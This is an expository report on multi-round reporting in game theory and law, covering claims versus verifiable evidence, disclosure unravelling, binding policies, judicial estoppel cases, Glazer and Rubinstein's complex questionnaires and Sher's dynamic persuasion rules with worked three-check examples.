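# Multi-round reporting: how an agent's earlier reports limit its later claims

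## Agents, testers, evidence and rounds

In multi-round reporting, a party with private information reports on it more than once to a party that lacks it. For example, a job candidate describes her experience and then answers questions about the description, or a witness gives a statement to the police and testifies in court months later. Earlier reports can limit what the reporting party can credibly say later, and the other party can use that limit when choosing its questions. Most of the theory comes from cryptography and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Psychologists who study interviews have tested related ideas on people.

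The *agent* has the private information and may be a person, a firm or an AI system. The *tester* receives the reports, asks the questions and decides what to accept. The *state* is the set of facts that the agent knows and the tester wants to learn. The tester rarely needs to know the whole state. It must decide something, such as whether to hire or to approve, and would say yes in some states and no in the rest. In most of the models, the agent wants a yes in every state.

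This difference of interests affects how strongly a true statement supports a conclusion. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give the example of an election with ten voters. Somebody who knows the views of all ten names three of them to an acquaintance and says they support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, she will take the three as typical and expect A to win. But if he is trying to persuade her that A will win, the three names are weak evidence, since he may have searched the ten for supporters of A. Choosing which true items to show and which to leave out is called *selection*. A tester that can verify what it receives can rule out lies, but it can rarely rule out omission, as Jiang (2019) remarks in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*.

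### Claims and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that the agent could make whatever the state is. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. This is a claim because a bad doctor could say the same words, and nobody can check what "best" means. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Evidence* is a message that the agent can produce only in some states, so producing it proves that the state is one of those. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) describes an unqualified candidate for a programming job who cannot answer when the interviewer asks how she would program a certain task. A qualified candidate could answer, so a good answer is evidence.

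In the formal models, each state *x* has a set σ(*x*) of messages that the agent can send in that state. A message that belongs to every such set is a claim. A message *m* that belongs to some but not all of them proves only that the true state is one in which *m* is available. Genuine evidence can therefore still be weak, if the tester would want to say no in many of the states in which the agent could produce it.

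Glazer and Rubinstein point out that a speaker who can prove a fact when it holds may be unable to prove that it does not hold. For example, someone with a receipt can show it, but someone without one can only claim to have none, and a person hiding a receipt can make the same claim.

### Three checks and time for one log

Suppose an agent ran three checks on a product. Each check either passed or failed, and all eight combinations of results are equally likely. The agent knows the results, but the tester doesn't. The tester wants to approve the product only if at least two checks passed. Each passed check yields a log that proves it passed, and the tester has time to open only one log.

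| Checks passed | Number of outcomes | What the tester would want | Can the agent show a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | approve | yes |
| 2 | 3 | approve | yes |
| 1 | 3 | refuse | yes |
| 0 | 1 | refuse | no |

If the tester had time to read two logs, it could approve every agent that showed two passes, refuse the others, and never be wrong. When the tester has time for only one, an agent with a single pass can show the same log as an agent with three. The agent has a pass to show in seven of the eight outcomes, but the tester wants to approve in only four of those seven.

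The limit of one log follows Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, where two aspects of a situation determine whether a request is justified. The speaker knows both aspects, and the listener can check at most one. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that best leads the listener to accept justified requests and reject unjustified ones. The same standard applies to the three logs. The tester makes an error when it approves a product it would have refused had it known the state, or refuses one it would have approved, and it wants to minimize the probability of an error.

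The tester can use one of two kinds of rule. Under a *static rule*, the agent presents one log it chooses, and the tester then decides. Under a *dynamic rule*, the agent first makes a claim, for instance that the first and third checks passed, and the tester then chooses which log to ask for. The problem is to find the best rule of each kind and determine whether the extra round lowers the probability of error, as it does in this example.

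### Equilibrium and binding policies

A rule can be judged only together with the agent's response to it. Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be honest or efficient, and a game may have several.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes an implausible equilibrium between a salesman and a buyer. The buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, and the salesman reports nothing informative. Neither can do better given what the other does, but the equilibrium requires a buyer who would disregard even precise, verified facts. Milgrom rules out such cases with a stricter notion, sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer must act in his own interest after every report, including those he never expected.

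So far the tester decides after it has seen the report. It could instead adopt a *binding policy*, which fixes in advance how it will respond to every possible report and which it cannot change later. Economists call this commitment, but cryptographers use that word for a short published string that fixes a message without revealing it, so "binding policy" is clearer here.

In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a television producer is less likely to be wrong if she commits to a rule before hearing the candidate. She wants a guest with strong views, whether hawk or dove. The candidate is a real hawk with probability 0.2, a real dove with probability 0.2, a pretender who can talk like either with probability 0.3, and an ignorant person who can only stay silent with probability 0.3. Suppose the producer makes no commitment and decides after hearing the candidate. Dovish talk rules out the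 hawk and the ignorant candidate, and a pretender (0.3) is more likely than a dove (0.2), so she turns the candidate away. She does the same after hawkish talk, so she invites nobody and is wrong whenever the candidate is real, with probability 0.4. If she instead commits to inviting anyone who talks like a hawk or a dove, she is wrong only about pretenders, with probability 0.3.

The first producer made the binding policy look valuable by mistakenly counting the pretender in full twice, once under each kind of talk. If the pretender plays the hawk half of the time and the dove the other half, dovish talk comes from a real dove with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or 4/7, and the producer does well to invite the speaker even if she has promised nothing. The pretender gets the invitation either way, so has no reason to change. The good outcome is therefore an equilibrium without a binding policy,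 provided the pretender mixes the two roles in roughly equal shares.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when the number of states is finite and the tester can only accept or reject, the best static rule the tester could commit to is also one it would follow in some equilibrium without commitment. Hart, Kremer and Perry reach a similar conclusion in *Evidence Games* for a tester that chooses the size of a reward. Under natural conditions on the evidence, the result is the same whether the tester commits to a rule beforehand or chooses the reward afterwards.

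The equivalence can fail when the tester has three possible responses instead of two, as Glazer and Rubinstein show. In that case, the tester does best to threaten a harsh response to a weak message, because the threat gives an agent with better evidence a reason to show it. But once a weak message has arrived, the tester would rather respond mildly. In Honryo's *Dynamic persuasion* (2018), the agent reveals verifiable arguments one after another at a cost, and the decision maker gains from binding itself to a policy with a random element. Whether a tester needs the power to bind itself therefore depends on the model.

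### One round of evidence: silence as bad news

The benchmark for everything that follows is a single round in which the agent can show as much evidence as it likes. Surprisingly, theory predicts that the agent will reveal the truth. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes of apples who may be vague about the number in a box but may not state a falsehood. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples in it he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Since buyers always assume the lowest number that fits the seller's words, he can do no better than to state the true number. Economists call this argument *unravelling*, and it applies even to a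 monopolist who will never meet his customers again.

Milgrom proves a more general version for a salesman with *N* pieces of data, each of which he may report or conceal but not misreport. The salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium his actual report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. Averaged over all possible data, the two estimates must be equal, because a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. The two estimates are therefore equal in every case, which means the salesman conceals nothing that would change the buyer's estimate. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude that forces this disclosure "extreme skepticism".

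Time limits already weaken the conclusion. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* observations. In the equilibrium he constructs, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. If there are three logs and the tester has time for only one, the tester sees a pass and learns nothing about the other two from this assumption, because no result is better than a pass.

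Unravelling also depends on Milgrom's explicit assumption that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that one could drop this assumption by making *N* random and impossible to verify, but he leaves that case aside. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up a problem of this kind by asking why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. Jiang cites him for a scenario in which the agent may have no evidence, and an agent with evidence can pretend to have none.

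An example shows why buyers then no longer assume the worst of a silent seller. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers, whatever their quality, have no proof of it. A silent seller may have no proof, in which case the average quality is 50, or may be hiding a poor result, and buyers cannot tell which. Their estimate for a silent seller settles at about 41, where the average quality of all silent sellers equals the quality of a seller who is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Sellers who can prove more than 41 do so, and those who can only prove less stay silent. The worst sellers gain from this, and some of the loss falls on sellers without proof, whom buyers value at 41 when they would otherwise have valued them at 50.

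Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find the same general pattern in a stock market model, where a manager discloses only news that is favourable enough. In Jiang's example, a new hedge fund trades with its own money for a while before it opens to investors. The investors do not know when this period began, so the manager can cut weak early months from the record. However long a record she shows, a worse stretch may have come before it, so the investors never quite stop doubting.

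### What a second round adds

In all of these one-round models, the agent knows the whole state and chooses what to show, and the tester can only discount what it sees. A dynamic rule lets the tester make part of that choice. Sher describes an interview too short to cover every qualification. A candidate who stresses her leadership can expect questions about projects she has led, while one who stresses her analytical ability may get a puzzle to solve. Either candidate may avoid making a false claim because the interviewer could ask for support she cannot supply.

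How much this restrains her depends on whether she can predict the next question. If she can, she can prepare for that question and, as Sher notes, lie about everything else. Her opening claim proves nothing by itself, since she could have made it in any state. But she had to make it without knowing the next question, and it is already on record when the interviewer chooses that question.

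## Why a consistent account can still be false

Each report an agent makes rules out some states and leaves the rest possible. If the agent with the three product checks says that at least two passed, four of the eight outcomes remain possible. An account, meaning all of the agent's reports together, is *consistent* if at least one state fits every report. In symbols, the account is consistent if *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₖ is not empty, where each *R*ᵢ is the set of states that the *i*-th report leaves possible.

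Checking the reports in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose the agent runs three checks and reports that at least two passed, later that the first failed, and later still that the third failed. Any two of these reports could be true together, but all three cannot, because two failures leave only one check that could have passed.

An account is true if the actual state belongs to all of these sets. A true account is therefore consistent, and an inconsistent account contains at least one false report, although the contradiction alone doesn't identify which. But an account is consistent as long as at least one state belongs to all the sets, even if it isn't the actual state. For example, an agent whose three checks all failed can say, without contradicting itself, that the first and third passed and the second failed.

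### Logic, evidence and rules against reversal

An agent's earlier reports limit what it can consistently say later, whether or not those reports were true. Suppose it has said that at least two of three checks passed and that the first failed. Those reports imply that the second and third passed, so the agent must answer any further question about the results accordingly to stay consistent.

Evidence limits the agent differently, because the evidence it can produce depends on the actual state. Suppose only the first check passed, and the agent claims that the first and third did. The claim is consistent, but if the tester asks for the third log, the agent has none to show.

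A rule can also punish or bar a reversal, even when the new report is true and the old one false. US courts apply such a rule, called *judicial estoppel*, which stops a party that has won with one position in a legal proceeding from later taking the contrary position because its interests have changed.

The US Supreme Court applied the rule to a state in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001, reproduced on FindLaw). In 1740 King George II had set the boundary between what are now the two states at the "Middle of the River" Piscataqua. In the 1970s the states went to court over lobster fishing rights and agreed that the phrase meant the middle of the main navigation channel. The Court accepted that reading in a 1977 judgment that fixed the boundary at sea. In 2000 New Hampshire sued again and argued that the river boundary ran along the Maine shore, which would have given it the entire river and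 a naval shipyard on an island in the harbour.

The Court asked whether New Hampshire's new position clearly contradicted its old one, whether the state had persuaded a court to accept the old one, and whether it would gain an unfair advantage from the change. The Court answered yes to all three and dismissed the lawsuit, though it did not treat these questions as a fixed formula. The second question matters because a reversal creates little risk of contradictory judgments if no court ever accepted the earlier position.

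The Court did not decide which state's account of the river's history was right. Judicial estoppel therefore holds a party to its first report without establishing that the report was true. A party that won with a position it knew to be false could likewise be barred from telling the truth later.

New Hampshire also said it would never have agreed to the 1977 judgment if it had known the history. The Court accepted that estoppel may be inappropriate when the earlier position was a mistake. But New Hampshire had researched the meaning of the phrase at length in the 1970s, and the documents it relied on in 2000 had been just as available then.

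In *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how courts should recognise a mistake. Thomas Keathley was repaying his creditors under a bankruptcy plan when he had a car accident with a driver employed by Buddy Ayers Construction. He told his bankruptcy lawyer that he intended to sue, but neither of them told the bankruptcy court. When he sued, the company argued that his silence barred the lawsuit, since a debtor who lists his property and leaves out a legal claim implies that he has none. The lower courts agreed. Under their rule, an omission could count as a mistake only if the debtor had not known the underlying facts or had no possible motive to conceal the claim.

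The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule and required courts to consider all the circumstances instead. Debtors nearly always know the facts of their own claims and could nearly always gain something by hiding them, so the rule made almost every omission look deliberate. The justices did not decide whether judicial estoppel applies in bankruptcy. In July 2026, the Fifth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Constr., Inc* (2026).

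Two separate opinions in the Supreme Court went further. Justice Thomas doubted that federal courts have the authority to apply the doctrine, and noted that the Court had apparently enforced it only once, against New Hampshire. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that the company would escape liability even though it had no part in the bankruptcy and nobody had misled it, while the creditors would lose any money that Keathley might have won. A penalty for inconsistency can therefore harm the people whom the earlier report misled.

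Courts are more lenient with a witness who changes her story. She may give the new version, but the other side can bring up the old one. Under the current rule (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*), a federal court normally admits outside evidence of the earlier statement only after she has had an opportunity to explain or deny it. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2024), the earlier statement counts as proof of its contents only if she made it under oath at a formal proceeding. Otherwise, the other side can use it only to attack her credibility.

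An order of the Supreme Court (2026) removes, from December 1, 2026, the requirement that a witness's earlier statement was made under oath, provided she testifies and the other side can cross-examine her about it. Suppose she told a friend that the car was red but says in court that it was blue. Under the present rule, the jury may use the first version only to conclude that she is unreliable, while under the new rule it may also conclude that the car was red.

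These rules apply only to people who change their position. An agent that chooses a false account at the start and keeps to it never triggers them.

### The argument that a fixed false story passes

How far can a tester get by asking more questions and comparing the answers? There is a simple argument that it may get nowhere. It rests on four premises:

1. The tester decides only by the agent's own answers, which it compares with one another and with the answers it is willing to accept.
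2. The agent can give any answer in any state, so its answers are claims and not evidence.
3. The agent knows of at least one state, *y*, in which the tester would accept an honest agent.
4. For every question the tester might ask, the agent can work out what an honest agent in *y* would answer.

If all four hold, the agent can choose *y* before the first question and answer everything as if *y* were the actual state. It makes no difference whether the tester picks questions at random or based on earlier answers. To see why, compare this agent with an honest one that really is in *y*. Both give the same answer to the first question, so the tester chooses the second question in the same way for both, and they again give the same answer. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The tester therefore accepts both agents with the same probability, and it can reject more false agents of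 this kind only by rejecting honest agents in *y* just as often.

For example, an agent whose three checks all failed can answer every question as if only the second had failed. If the tester asks how many checks passed, the agent says two. It says no if asked whether the first two checks had the same result, and yes if asked whether the number of failures was odd. The tester could keep asking about the results without finding a contradiction.

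The agent must choose its state once, though, and base every answer on it. If it invents whichever answer sounds best at each question, it can easily contradict itself, for example by saying that at least two checks passed and then admitting to two failures. Consistency checks therefore catch agents that improvise, but they can miss an agent that settles on a false state before the first question.

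The argument fails if any of its premises is false. When the agent is asked for a log, it is no longer true that every answer is available in every state. The argument also assumes that an acceptable state exists. If the agent claims something that could not be true in any state, such as a false statement about numbers, there is no honest agent for it to imitate. Interactive proofs make use of this fact.

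The tester may also learn facts from other sources. Suppose the agent says that the third check passed on a Tuesday, and the tester later learns that the test machine was switched off all that week. The agent's reports still agree with one another, but no longer with everything the tester knows. An agent that foresees which facts the tester will learn can choose a *y* that matches the actual state on all of them and differs only elsewhere. This is one reason to expect a careful false account to stay close to the truth. The strategy does not protect the agent against facts it cannot foresee, and it is impossible if every acceptable state conflicts with something the tester will learn.

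Questioning a second witness separately creates a similar difficulty. Two agents can both answer from *y* if they agreed on every detail in advance, but each has to guess what the other will say about any detail they left open.

The remaining premise is that the agent can work out the right answers. A tester with no evidence, outside facts or second witness could still try to make this too hard for the agent.

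### A questionnaire designed to be hard to game

Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) formalize this hope in *Complex Questionnaires*. They call the state the agent's *profile*. The tester wants to accept agents whose profile is in a set *A* of *n* profiles and refuse all others. It asks a list of yes/no questions, each about whether the agent's profile belongs to a particular set, and cannot verify any answer. A *response* is a complete list of answers, and the tester accepts exactly those responses that an honest agent with a profile in *A* would give. The agent answers the whole list at once, so the model has only one round, but each answer still limits which other answers can accompany it.

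Some agents answer honestly without thinking about the consequences, while the others are cheats, who ignore their true profile and try to produce an acceptable response. The tester's first priority is to treat every honest agent correctly. Among the questionnaires that achieve this, it looks for the one that gives a cheat the smallest chance of success.

A cheat does not know the list of acceptable responses but can detect some patterns in it. A cheat of *rank* *d*, where *d* is a whole number, detects every rule by which up to *d* answers determine the answer to one more question. A cheat of rank 0 notices only questions to which every acceptable response gives the same answer. A cheat of rank 1 also notices rules such as "whoever says no to question 1 says yes to question 3". The cheat then chooses at random among all the responses that obey the rules it has found, so its probability of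 success is the number of acceptable responses divided by the number of responses that obey those rules.

Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with a tester who wants scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. The tester could ask about each field in turn. Four of the eight possible responses contain at least two yeses and are therefore acceptable. A cheat of rank 0 finds no pattern in these four, since no single field is necessary, and succeeds with probability 1/2. A cheat of rank 1 notices that every acceptable response with a no for one field has a yes for both others. Only the four acceptable responses obey that rule, so this cheat always succeeds.

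The tester could instead ask whether the scholar knows each of three books that span two fields: Richard Posner's *Sex and Reason* (law and economics), Lawrence Friedman's *The Book Club Murder* (law and history), and Robert Fogel's *Which Road to the Past?* (economics and history). The example assumes that a scholar knows a book exactly when both of its fields interest him.

| Books the agent claims to know | Who would honestly answer this way | Tester's decision |
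|---|---|---|
| all three | scholars interested in all three fields | accept |
| *Sex and Reason* only | scholars of law and economics only | accept |
| *The Book Club Murder* only | scholars of law and history only | accept |
| *Which Road to the Past?* only | scholars of economics and history only | accept |
| none | scholars interested in one field or none | refuse |
| any two (three different responses) | nobody | refuse |

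Nobody can honestly claim to know exactly two of the books, because any two of them cover all three fields, and a scholar interested in all three fields would also know the third book. The three responses that claim exactly two books are therefore inconsistent in the sense defined earlier.

The change of questions defeats the cheat of rank 1, because no single answer now determines another. For example, in the acceptable responses, either answer to *Sex and Reason* can occur with either answer to *The Book Club Murder*. The cheat has to guess among all eight responses and succeeds with probability 1/2. The number of yeses must be odd, so any two answers determine the third, and a cheat of rank 2 still succeeds every time.

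Against a cheat of rank 1, the tester can do better by keeping the three book questions and adding four more, each describing exactly one of the four acceptable profiles. One asks whether the scholar is interested in all three fields, another whether he is interested in law and economics but not history, and so on. If the cheat says yes to one of these four, the patterns it knows determine all its other answers, and it succeeds. If it says no to all four, it can answer the book questions in any of eight ways without breaking a pattern it can see, and all eight fail. Only 4 of the 12 responses that fit the patterns it can see are therefore acceptable, so it succeeds with probability 1/3. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no questionnaire can reduce this probability further when there are four acceptable profiles and the cheat has rank 1.

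Asking another question can make a cheat more likely to succeed. Suppose the tester asks only about *Sex and Reason* and about the two profiles that combine history with exactly one other field. A cheat of rank 1 succeeds with probability 3/4. If the tester also asks about interest in all three fields, the probability rises to 4/5, because the new question splits one acceptable response into two and creates no new way to fail.

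### Why many acceptable profiles help the tester

The first general result is that, when the tester uses an optimal questionnaire, the cheat's probability of success depends only on its rank and on *n*, the number of acceptable profiles, and not on the number of unacceptable ones. To prove this, Glazer and Rubinstein start with any questionnaire that treats honest agents correctly and pick one unacceptable profile. They reword each question to which an honest agent with that profile would answer yes, so that he would now answer no. Swapping yes and no does not change how much a cheat can infer. They then narrow every question to ask only about acceptable profiles. Honest agents with unacceptable profiles now answer no to every question, however many such profiles there are, while every acceptable profile still produces at least one yes. The narrowing does not change the acceptable responses,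 so the cheat's chance of success stays the same.

The second result is that for a cheat of any fixed rank, the probability of success falls towards zero extremely fast as *n* grows. The tester needs a set of questions in which no *d* answers determine another. This holds if, for every group of *d* + 1 questions, each combination of yeses and noes occurs in some acceptable response. The cheat then sees no pattern. With *m* questions, it must guess among 2*ᵐ* responses, of which at most *n* are acceptable, so it succeeds with probability at most *n*/2*ᵐ*. Glazer and Rubinstein use a theorem that Kleitman and Spencer proved in 1973, that the largest possible *m* grows exponentially with *n*. Since *m* is an exponent in the formula, the cheat's chance falls double exponentially.

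For rank 1 and an even *n*, the questions can be constructed by choosing one acceptable profile and having each question ask about a different group that consists of exactly half the acceptable profiles, including the chosen one. Any two of these groups share the chosen profile, each contains a profile that the other lacks, and at least one acceptable profile is in neither. All four combinations of answers to the two questions are therefore possible, so neither answer determines the other. Choosing the scholar interested in all three fields produces the three book questions.

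| Acceptable profiles | Questions | Chance that a cheat of rank 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 6 | 10 | about 1 in 170 |
| 8 | 35 | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 10 | 126 | less than 1 in 10³⁶ |

The result requires that the cheat's rank, *d*, stay fixed while the number of acceptable profiles, *n*, grows. If *d* is at least *n* − 1, the cheat always succeeds, whatever the tester asks. This is because at most *n* − 1 well-chosen questions are needed to tell the acceptable profiles apart, and a cheat of that rank can work out every other answer from its answers to those. If only two profiles are acceptable, for example, even a cheat of rank 1 always succeeds, so a tester that accepts few profiles gains little from complexity.

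### What the cheat is not allowed to do

Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that these numbers depend on strong assumptions about the cheat. One is that the cheat may notice patterns among acceptable responses but cannot copy any of those responses. They compare the cheat to someone trying to get into a party uninvited, who notices that every guest in a white uniform also wears a navy emblem but could not reproduce any one guest's full outfit.

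The comparison is convincing for rank 0, where the cheat needs only a general impression, but less convincing for higher ranks. The 126 questions form 7,875 pairs, and under the model, a cheat could detect any dependency in any pair without remembering a single complete response. In practice, one accepted applicant who shares his answers would help a cheat more than all of the patterns. The tester could respond by changing the questions for each new applicant, so that old answers no longer fit.

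New questions would not stop a cheat that understands what they mean. In the model, the cheat sees only strings of yeses and noes and cannot work out the profiles from them, so it cannot tell that nobody would honestly claim to know exactly two of the three books. But someone who recognises the authors could guess what the tester is looking for, pose as a scholar of law and economics, and claim to know only *Sex and Reason*. Even with 126 questions, such a cheat would only have to ask, for each one, whether its chosen profile belongs to the group. Its work grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the odds against a cheat that looks for patterns grow exponentially.

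The questionnaire therefore works only while the cheat does not know what the tester wants or how the questions relate to it. Glazer and Rubinstein similarly prefer the question about *Sex and Reason* to a direct question about interest in both law and economics. An honest person would answer both the same way, but the direct question reveals more about what the tester wants. How well a tester can disguise its interest depends on the indirect questions available, and 126 natural ones may be hard to find.

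The cheat in the model also ignores its true profile, though using it can sometimes work better. A scholar interested only in law would honestly say that he knows none of the three books. If he changes any one answer to yes, his response is always acceptable, whereas the cheat of rank 1 succeeds only half the time. The questionnaire with seven questions prevents this lie because every acceptable response contains at least two yeses. In an earlier model from 2012, Glazer and Rubinstein assumed that the cheat starts from its true profile, so the tester has to design its acceptance conditions around that habit.

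The model assumes that honest agents never make mistakes. This assumption matters more as the list of questions grows, because the tester accepts only exact matches. If an honest agent had an independent 1 percent chance of a slip on each question, it would answer all 35 questions correctly with probability 0.70 and all 126 with probability 0.28. With 126 questions, the tester would therefore refuse most honest agents. It could tolerate a few errors to avoid this, but that would also make cheating easier.

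For an agent that can copy an accepted response or reason back to the profiles, complexity only adds effort. Glazer and Rubinstein say that the tester would be "helpless" against a cheat that knew all the acceptable responses. The extra effort may still cause a person who has to invent details aloud to make mistakes, and experiments can measure this. But an agent with enough time and skill can satisfy all four premises of the argument, and further questions about the same story will not expose it. The tester needs something the agent cannot supply by calculation, such as the log of a check that never passed.

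## Asking for evidence after a claim

In the three-log example, the tester has time for only one log, but it may use that time better if it hears a claim before choosing the log. Sher works out when this helps and by how much.

### Claim, request and reply

Sher divides the states into *accept states*, in which the tester would say yes if it knew the facts, and *reject states*, in which it would say no. A dynamic rule works in four steps:

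1. The agent claims that the state is *z*, which may be false.
2. The tester picks at random one of the items of evidence that an agent in *z* could produce, and asks for it. With some probability it may instead refuse at once.
3. The agent presents one item that it has.
4. The tester accepts if this is the item it asked for, and otherwise refuses.

The rule specifies the probability *g*(*z*, *m*) that the tester asks for item *m* after the claim *z*. For each claim, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability that the tester refuses without asking for anything.

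Suppose the true state is *x* and the agent claims *z*. The tester asks only for items in σ(*z*), and the agent has only the items in σ(*x*), so the agent succeeds when the tester happens to pick an item that belongs to both sets. The agent makes whichever claim gives it the best chance, so its probability of success is

α(*x*) = max over *z* of Σ *g*(*z*, *m*), summed over all *m* in both σ(*z*) and σ(*x*).

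An agent that passed only the first check might claim to have passed the first two. If the tester then asks for one of the two logs, each with probability 1/2, the agent can produce only the first, so it succeeds half of the time. The probability of an error is α(*x*) in a reject state and 1 − α(*x*) in an accept state.

Sher proves that if the agent can present evidence only once, a longer conversation is no better for the tester than one claim followed by one request. In any longer exchange, the agent's best play determines, for each state, the probability that the tester accepts after seeing a given item. The tester can replace that exchange by asking the agent to claim a state, then requesting each item with the probability calculated for that state. Lying is no more attractive in the short version, because an agent that lacks the requested item is certain to fail, whereas in the longer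 exchange it might still have persuaded the tester. If the tester has time for *n* items, the same argument applies with each bundle of up to *n* items counted as one.

### The best rule as a linear program

To find the best rule, Sher minimizes the total probability of error, Σ *p*(*x*)μ(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of state *x* and μ(*x*) is the probability of an error in that state. The tester chooses the request probabilities subject to two kinds of constraint:

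- For each accept state *x*, 1 − μ(*x*) equals the sum of *g*(*x*, *m*) over all *m* in σ(*x*). An honest agent in *x* has every item the tester could request, so it fails only if the tester refuses at once.
- For each reject state *y* and each accept state *x*, μ(*y*) is at least the sum of *g*(*x*, *m*) over the items in both σ(*x*) and σ(*y*). An agent in *y* could claim *x*, so the tester errs in *y* at least as often as that lie would succeed.

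Every expression in the problem is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a *linear program*, which computers can solve efficiently.

The constraints do not cover the case where an agent in one accept state does better by claiming another. Sher shows that this omission is harmless. Suppose an agent in *x* would gain by claiming *x*′. The tester could then change its response to the claim *x* so that it requests equally often, after either claim, the items that the two states share. Agents in *x* would succeed more often, and agents in reject states would gain nothing that the claim *x*′ did not already offer them, so the original rule was not the best one.

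### The three logs, state by state

Glazer and Rubinstein solved the three-log problem in 2004, with three aspects that each have the value 0 or 1 in place of the logs. Their rule is to ask the agent to name two aspects with the value 1, then check one of the two at random. They proved that no other rule errs less often. The state-by-state solution below is this report's own calculation from Sher's program, and it gives the same answer.

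Under a static rule, the tester decides in advance which logs it will accept:

- If it accepts no log, it is wrong in all four accept states, so it errs with probability 4/8.
- If it accepts only log 1, it is wrong when only the first check passed and when only the second and third did, so it errs with probability 2/8.
- If it accepts log 1 or log 2, every agent with at least two passes can show one of them. The tester is wrong only when the first check alone or the second check alone passed, again with probability 2/8.
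- If it accepts any log, it is wrong about all three agents with a single pass and errs with probability 3/8.

The logs are interchangeable, so this list covers every case, and the best static rule errs with probability 2/8.

Suppose the tester asks the agent to name two passed checks, then tosses a fair coin to decide which log to open. An agent with at least two passes names two of them and always succeeds. An agent with only one pass must also name a failed check, so it succeeds half the time. The table compares this rule with the static rule that accepts log 1 or log 2, and with a rule where the tester always opens the lower-numbered of the two named logs.

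| Checks that passed | What the tester would want | Chance of approval: show log 1 or 2 | Chance of approval: name two, one opened at random | Chance of approval: name two, lower number opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only | refuse | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 only | refuse | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
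| 3 only | refuse | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| none | refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of error** | | **2/8** | **1.5/8** | **2/8** |

The coin lowers the probability of error from 25 percent to 18.75 percent. It also treats the three agents with a single pass alike, while the static rule approves two of them and refuses the third.

The program shows that no dynamic rule can do better. Write μ₁₂ for the error when only the first two checks passed, μ₁ for the error when only the first did, and so on. After the claim that only the first two checks passed, let the tester ask for log 1 with probability *a* and for log 2 with probability *b*. The constraints then say that μ₁₂ = 1 − *a* − *b*, that μ₁ is at least *a*, and that μ₂ is at least *b*. Adding them gives

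μ₁₂ + μ₁ + μ₂ ≥ 1.

The other two pairs of checks give similar inequalities. The sum of all three is

(μ₁₂ + μ₁₃ + μ₂₃) + 2(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃) ≥ 3.

The six errors therefore add up to at least 1.5. Since each state has probability 1/8, the tester errs with probability at least 1.5/8, which is the coin's error probability.

Glazer and Rubinstein call this kind of inequality the *L-principle*. In its general form, if every item available in an accept state is also available in at least one of a group of reject states, the errors in all these states add up to at least 1.

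Sher shows that the L-principle holds for every dynamic rule but does not always determine the best one. In his example, an agent can prove failures as well as passes, and the tester wants to approve if the number of passes is even. The best static rule accepts proof of any failure and errs with probability 3/8. The best dynamic rule asks about one of the three checks at random. An agent with an odd number of passes needs to lie about only one check, so it goes undetected with probability 2/3, and the tester errs with probability 1/3. The L-principle alone would allow an error probability of 1/4.

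### Why a predictable question adds nothing

When the tester always opens the lower-numbered log, the error returns to 2/8. An agent that passed only the first check names the first and second, and one that passed only the second names the second and third, because each knows the tester will open the one log it has. An agent that passed only the third check fails because log 3 is never the lower-numbered of two. The tester approves exactly the agents that can show log 1 or log 2, so it could have used the static rule without asking for a claim.

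The same is true of any rule that follows each claim with a request the agent can foresee. The agent can find a claim that leads to a request it can meet, and make that claim. The tester could get the same result by publishing the list of items it might request and letting the agent bring one. Sher proves this by adding one requirement to his program, that every request probability be 0 or 1. The solution is then the best static rule. A second round therefore reduces the error only if the tester gains by making its requests unpredictable.

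The tester also errs more often if its choice is partly predictable. Suppose it opens the lower-numbered log with probability *q*, and the agent knows this. An agent that passed only the first check succeeds with probability *q*, and one that passed only the third succeeds with probability 1 − *q*. An agent that passed only the second can choose whether its log is the lower or the higher of the two, so it succeeds with the larger of these probabilities. The tester therefore errs with probability (1 + max(*q*, 1 − *q*))/8. If it opens the lower-numbered log 70 percent of the time, the error is 1.7/8, and the tester loses two fifths of the reduction in error that a fair coin would give.

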